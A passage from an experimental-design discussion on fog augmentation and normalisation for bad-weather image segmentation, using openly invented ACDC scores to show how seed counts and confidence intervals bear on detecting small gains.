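| Gradient, three steps | 6 | 6 | 12 | 80 |

The learning-rate schedule stretches with the number of epochs. More epochs may not be the best use of the extra compute, so the experiment should include another random version that trains on the clear photograph and three different mixtures for 80 epochs. This version also uses 12 units per photograph, so it matches the gradient search in both epochs and passes. A version that also searches fog density would need the control with skewed random strengths.

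Each method gets the same number of tuning trials, say 20, on bad-weather photographs from BDD100K. The researchers look at ACDC scores only after all the settings are final. They then train each of the six main combinations with five random seeds, for 30 runs.

Here are invented ACDC scores for two of the combinations, both with ordinary normalisation.

| Seed | Random | Worst of 4 |
|---|---|---|
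| 1 | 45.1 | 46.9 |
| 2 | 46.3 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 44.6 | 47.2 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| 5 | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| Mean | 45.5 | 46.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The difference between the means is 1.0 point. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66^2}{5}+\frac{0.59^2}{5}}\approx 0.40,$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.9 points. Five seeds are only just enough to detect a one-point gain when scores vary this much. If the standard deviations were twice as large, the interval would run from −0.8 to 2.8. With a single run of each method, as in most of the studies above, the worse method would come out ahead about one time in eight.

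Now take all six combinations, again with invented means.

| Mixing | Ordinary normalisation | Split normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.5 | 46.3 |
| Worst of 4 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| Gradient | 46.2 | 47.1 |

A paper that compared gradient-chosen mixing and split normalisation with plain random mixing would report a gain of 1.6 points, but half of that comes from the normalisation, which also adds 0.8 points to random mixing. Testing all six combinations also gives a more precise estimate of the search's effect, because each kind of mixing has ten runs. Averaged over both normalisations, worst-of-4 beats random mixing by 0.75 points, with an interval of about 0.2 to 1.3 if the standard deviation is 0.6 throughout.

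It is much harder to tell whether the search works better with split normalisation, as Wang and colleagues' results suggest it does for AugMax. In the table, gradient-chosen mixing beats random mixing by 0.8 points with the split layer and by 0.7 without it. The 0.1-point difference between these gains has a standard error of 0.54 because it combines the errors of four means. Detecting even a half-point difference would take about 23 seeds for each combination of mixing method and normalisation.
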